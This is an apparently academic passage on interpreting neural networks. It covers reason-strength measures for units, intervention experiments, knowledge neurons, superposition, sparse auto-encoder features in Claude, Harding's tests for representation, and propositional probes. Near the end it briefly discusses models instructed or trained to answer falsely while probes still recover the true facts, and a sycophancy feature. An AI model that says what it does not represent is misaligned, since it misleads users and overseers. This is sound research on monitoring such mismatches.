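Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, assign a proposition to every unit in a network, much as McCulloch and Pitts did, but they treat propositions as sets of situations. For a network that classifies pictures, a situation is a picture together with its correct label. Their method has four steps:

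1. Run the network on each situation in a chosen set, and record the unit's activation, a.
2. Take the unit's proposition to be the set of situations in which a is positive.
3. To find how strongly the unit supports some other proposition, multiply the weight of each situation by eᵃ, so that situations with high activation count for more.
4. Compare the odds of that proposition before and after this reweighting.

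The strength of the unit's support is then

½ log (odds after / odds before).

A positive strength counts for the proposition and a negative one against it. For the prey unit at θ = 3, a is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it is silent, so each firing has a weight of about 2.72 and each silent moment a weight of 1. In the earlier figures for 1,000 moments, the 100 moments with a fly (90 firings and 10 silences) have a total weight of 255, and the 900 without a fly have a total weight of 977. The weighting raises the odds of a fly from 0.11 to 0.26, which gives a strength of 0.43.

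Hornischer and Leitgeb call the unit's list of activations a reason. A reason can support several propositions at once. Reasons can also be added, so one can interpret a group of units by adding their activations in each situation and applying the same formula to the totals. The account suits units that respond to several unrelated things, which are common in trained networks.

### Whether the strength measure allows for error

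If a unit's proposition is the set of situations in which its activation is positive, the unit can never be active when that proposition is false. McCulloch and Pitts's theory had the same defect.

The strength measure seems to help, because a unit can support a proposition that is false on a particular occasion. In Hornischer and Leitgeb's example, a unit has a strength of 2.36 for the proposition that a picture shows the digit 3, so the reweighting multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112. If that unit is highly active for a picture of an 8, it supports a false proposition.

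But something can support a false claim without being false itself. Black clouds are a reason to expect rain, and if the day stays dry, they were misleading but not false. The strength also describes the unit's behaviour over the whole set of situations, so it is 2.36 whether the unit is active or inactive for a particular picture.

The measure doesn't select the digit as the content either. The prey unit's strength for "there is a fly" is 0.43, but its strength for "the prey unit is firing" is 0.5, the highest possible value. The same holds for graded units if all situations count equally. Among sets of any given size, the one with the greatest strength contains the situations in which the unit is most active, so the strongest proposition is always that the unit's activation exceeds some level. Hornischer and Leitgeb avoid this result in practice by considering only propositions of interest,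 such as the ten about digits. Usher used the same remedy when he allowed only classes of objects as candidates.

Training provides a better basis for counting a unit's activity as an error, at least for the output units. Training adjusted the weights until the output unit for 3 was more active than the others when the picture showed a 3. On a teleosemantic account, its high activity for an 8 is therefore false. No one labelled the units in the middle of the network, and training changed them only to improve the output. When Hornischer and Leitgeb trained three networks from different random starting weights, different middle units came to support "3", while the output units had the same roles in all three.

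### Changing twenty units, and five

The digit network was a version of LeNet, an early design for recognizing handwritten numerals, and it classified over 99% of new pictures correctly. Hornischer and Leitgeb calculated strengths from 1,024 labeled pictures. Units in the early layers had low strengths for and against digits, and those in later layers had much higher ones.

They then tested whether these strengths predicted the effect of changing the units. In one test, they took pictures of a given digit and found the 20 units, out of 128 in a late layer, that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each unit's activation a with m − 3a, where m is the unit's average activation. For example, a unit with an average of 0.2 and a current activation of −1 would go to 3.2. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time.

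The other test was harder because the network had to give a particular wrong answer, the target digit. The researchers used pictures of other digits and changed the 20 units that most strongly supported the target, this time to m − 5a. The network gave the target digit about 60% of the time, except when the target was 3, 4 or 9. Adding a training term that rewarded output units for strongly supporting their own digits raised the success rate to between 60% and 80% for every digit.

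These results are evidence that the network uses the information in those groups of units. They are weak evidence about any one unit, since 20 units are nearly a sixth of the layer, and the new activations may be ones that no real picture would produce. Changing 20 randomly chosen units in the same way would be a useful comparison, particularly for the easier test, in which any wrong digit counted as a success.

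Hornischer and Leitgeb needed fewer units to change a small language model's judgement of film reviews. They found the five units, out of 896 in the last layer, that most strongly supported classifying a review as positive, and the five that most strongly opposed it. Changing these ten units reversed the model's answer for 97.9% of the reviews it had correctly called positive. The corresponding change reversed 98.6% of its correct negative answers.

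The units in the last layer can't only be pushing the model towards one answer regardless of the review, because the researchers chose them using prompts that asked for the word "positive" or "negative" and tested them using prompts that asked for the letter a or b. Similar changes also made the model write more or less favourably about *Titanic*. Still, the units could concern the tone of what the model is about to write rather than the proposition that a reviewer liked a film.

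### Sentiment neurons, knowledge neurons and superposition

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network only to predict the next character in product reviews, and found a single unit that tracked sentiment. They could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing this unit's value. The "sentiment neuron" became a well-known example of a unit with a recognizable meaning, although sentiment is a property of a text and not a complete proposition.

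Work published in 2022 located facts in small sets of units called knowledge neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea as treating each unit like a table entry, with a form of words as the key and a piece of knowledge as the value. On this view, changing the units should change what the model treats as a fact.

Niu and colleagues concluded that this was "at best, an oversimplification". They extended the same kind of analysis to grammatical tasks and found that these weights store complex patterns, some about syntax and some about meaning, which in their view don't amount to knowledge. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact, so a model may not depend on any particular one. *Knowledge Localization* (2025)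 adds that assigning each fact to a few units is too rigid and leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words.

Chalmers describes a related experiment from 2022 in which Meng and colleagues changed a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could complete both sentences. The edit seems to have changed what the model produces in response to certain words more than it changed a belief about where the tower is.

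Another account from 2022, known as superposition, explains why single units are often hard to interpret. A network can handle more features than it has units if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity and the patterns overlap. In a simple all-or-none version, six features can share four units:

| In view | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
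| Leaf | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pebble | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shadow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raindrop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is active for a fly, a leaf or a pebble, so by itself it has the disjunction problem. A threshold unit with a threshold of 2 and inputs of weight 1 from units 1 and 2 fires only for a fly, provided that only one thing is in view. If a leaf and a reed appear together, units 1, 2 and 3 are all active, and the threshold unit fires even though there is no fly. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

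### Units, directions and larger patterns

In a network with graded units, the pattern for a feature is usually a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions among the units' activations. Multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results measures how far the current activity lies along that direction. A threshold unit computes the same kind of sum. When researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from a network's activity, and give it a cut-off, they are in effect adding a threshold unit whose weights specify the direction.

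Whether a feature belongs to a single unit or to a pattern of units can depend on which network is being described. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers trained a second network, a sparse auto-encoder, to re-encode the model's activity using 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of these units seemed interpretable, though Claude did the interpreting. One responded mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying the corresponding activity in Claude made it keep talking about the bridge. That unit in the auto-encoder corresponds to a direction in Claude's activity that is spread over many units.

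Directions generally seem to carry content better than single units do, because they can separate features that share units. The film review results show that a few units can still have a large effect, but those units were chosen for how they responded to reviews and might well respond to other things in other texts.

A direction may also be too limited to represent a complicated state of affairs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether language models track which objects are in each of seven boxes as a text describes changes to their contents. Probes could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from the model's activity at the final token (a token is a word or part of one). These low scores are hard to dismiss because the scoring could overrate even a probe that always answered "not present". The models may instead leave the information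 spread over the activity at many words and combine it when a question requires it.

### Harding's three tests

To decide whether a unit or a direction represents something, one needs a standard that experiments can apply. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria, which draw on the theories of content described earlier, and a test for each:

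- **Information.** The activity carries information about a property if a probe can learn to predict the property from it, including for inputs that the probe has not seen before.
- **Use.** The network uses this information if removing it from the activity, while leaving other information alone, makes the network's output worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity misrepresents an input if correcting the information, again leaving the rest alone, improves the output in the way one would expect.

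It matters how the model's output changes. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are" after a singular subject. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A shift from "is" to "was" would also make the answer worse, but would not show that the model had been using the subject's number. As an example of misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because its activity represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activity to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

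The prey unit can pass all three tests if its task is to catch flies. Its firing helps to predict flies, and silencing it would stop the animal from catching any. At θ = 3, the unit is wrong about flies in 55 of 1,000 moments, and correcting it in those moments would make the tongue respond correctly every time. If the property being tested is instead that all three detectors are active, there is nothing to correct, because the idealized unit is never wrong about that. The misrepresentation test therefore supports saying that the unit represents flies rather than active detectors, but only because someone has specified the task. Harding accepts that representation is relative to a task on this account.

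One can compare a middle unit in the trained digit network with a direction in a trained network that plays the board game Othello. Chalmers describes work in which probes could read from the Othello network's activity whether a given square had a black tile.

| Test | One middle unit: "the picture shows a 3" | One direction: "there is a black tile on e4" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Likely to pass if the unit has a high strength for "3" | Passes, since a probe can tell when there is a black tile there |
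| Use | Unknown, since the researchers changed 20 units together | Good evidence, since changing the activity to "white tile" changes the network's moves to suit |
| Misrepresentation | Would need a misread picture that the network gets right once this unit is corrected | Researchers can produce an error deliberately, but a natural one would need a bad move that correcting the activity puts right |

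There is reason to expect the middle unit to do poorly on use. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained the digit network with dropout, a standard technique. At each training step, they randomly switched off about half of the units in that layer, so the network had to learn to work without any particular one of them.

It is also hard to change a single unit without affecting other information. A unit that helps to carry several features has only one activation, so changing it will usually affect all of them. An all-or-none unit allows even less control because it can only be turned on or off. Changing the activity along a direction, by contrast, can leave the activity at right angles to it unchanged. Superposition makes this separation imperfect, because the directions for different features aren't all at right angles, but intervening on a direction still comes much closer to what Harding's tests require.

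The Othello intervention is like pressing on someone's eyeball and making them see light. The real board has a black tile on e4, but the altered activity corresponds to a white one, and the network plays as if the tile were white. It is natural to call the altered activity false, because before the intervention the activity varied with the board and guided the moves.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but argues that the third test, misrepresentation, doesn't explain a system's failures on its own and needn't be part of a test for representation. Chalmers treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a requirement on theories of content, not as something that determines a state's content. This seems the better way to keep the criterion, since a state could represent something without ever being wrong, but a theory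 that made error impossible would not distinguish representing something from merely carrying information about it.

### Reading who lives where

The Othello probes need a separate direction for each fact. That is manageable for a board with 64 squares but not for everything that a text might describe. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build propositions from parts instead. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method works like this:

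1. One set of probes looks for names in the model's activity at each token, and another looks for countries. Each name or country has its own direction, and a probe reports the best match if it exceeds a threshold.
2. For each country, the method measures how strongly the activity there is bound to the activity at each name.
3. It pairs the country with the name that has the highest score, and reports that this person lives there.

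The binding step builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, in which Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that the activity at "Alice" has one part for the name and another that links it to "Laos". The linking part isn't specific to Alice. It is more like a tag that marks two words as a pair, much as red and square need something to join them when a blue circle is also in view.

To find where the model stores these tags, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between them, which reduced the model's choice between Laos and Peru to chance. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, that together restored the right answer. The relevant changes lay within 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activity. When they swapped the model's activity for two people in just those dimensions, the model answered as if the people had swapped countries.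 Swapping the same number of randomly chosen dimensions did not have this effect.

Each test text described where two people lived, what they did for work and what they liked to eat, which makes six propositions. Feng and colleagues compared the probes with simply asking the model:

| Text | Probes get all six right | Model's answers get all six right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% |
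| The same facts as a short story | 55% | 93% |
| The story in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Simple sentences, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |
| The story in Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0% |

Getting all six right is a strict standard, and the probes often missed only one or two. They had trouble detecting foods in the Spanish stories, for example. When a text described three people, the binding scores also did not clearly separate the second from the third.

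No single unit could replace these probes, because the direction for a name is a pattern over thousands of units and binding is a relation between activity at two different words. A unit that responded only to Laos would be equally active whether Alice or Bob lived there.

However, what the probes recover from the activity is closer to a pair, such as Alice and Laos, than to a complete proposition. They detect a person and a country, and the researchers supply "lives in" because it is the only relation between a person and a country in their texts. If a story said that Alice had left Laos for good, the method might well still produce "Alice lives in Laos".

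One of Feng and colleagues' tests comes close to a natural case of misrepresentation. They gave a model texts implying, for example, that a nurse was male and a chief executive was female, then checked whether the model's activity bound "CEO" more strongly to "male" or to "female". The binding was correct more often when the facts fitted the stereotype, but the model's answers were even more biased. When the activity binds a female chief executive to "male", it seems to misrepresent the text before the model answers. Harding's test would be to correct the binding and see whether the model then gives her the right gender.

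### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, propositions and attitudes, and by this distinction, finding an active concept in a network is not enough to show a proposition or an attitude. He contrasts current methods with an ideal he calls thought logging, a continuous record of what a system judges and aims at. One entry might record that the system has the goal of winning a chess game, and the next that it has a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. A list of active concepts would contain only items such as chess, queen and winning, and would be the same if the system were trying to lose.

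Sparse auto-encoders mostly produce lists of concepts, though Chalmers mentions a unit that may correspond to the proposition that some computer code is unsafe. Other units may not correspond to concepts at all. For example, the auto-encoder for Claude had a unit that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but the model could be sycophantic without representing the concept of sycophancy.

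Propositional probes go further by pairing concepts, but the model's attitude to the resulting propositions remains uncertain. Feng and colleagues describe the propositions as the model's beliefs about a text. When the model was told to answer the opposite, the probes still showed Alice bound to Laos, while the model's answers placed her elsewhere. The model may believe that she lives in Laos and say otherwise, or it may only have kept track of what the text says, as a reader of a novel does without believing it. A system that aimed to move Alice to Laos might bind the two in the same way. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to find out how else the model uses the pair, for example whether it relies on it when planning a visit to Alice.
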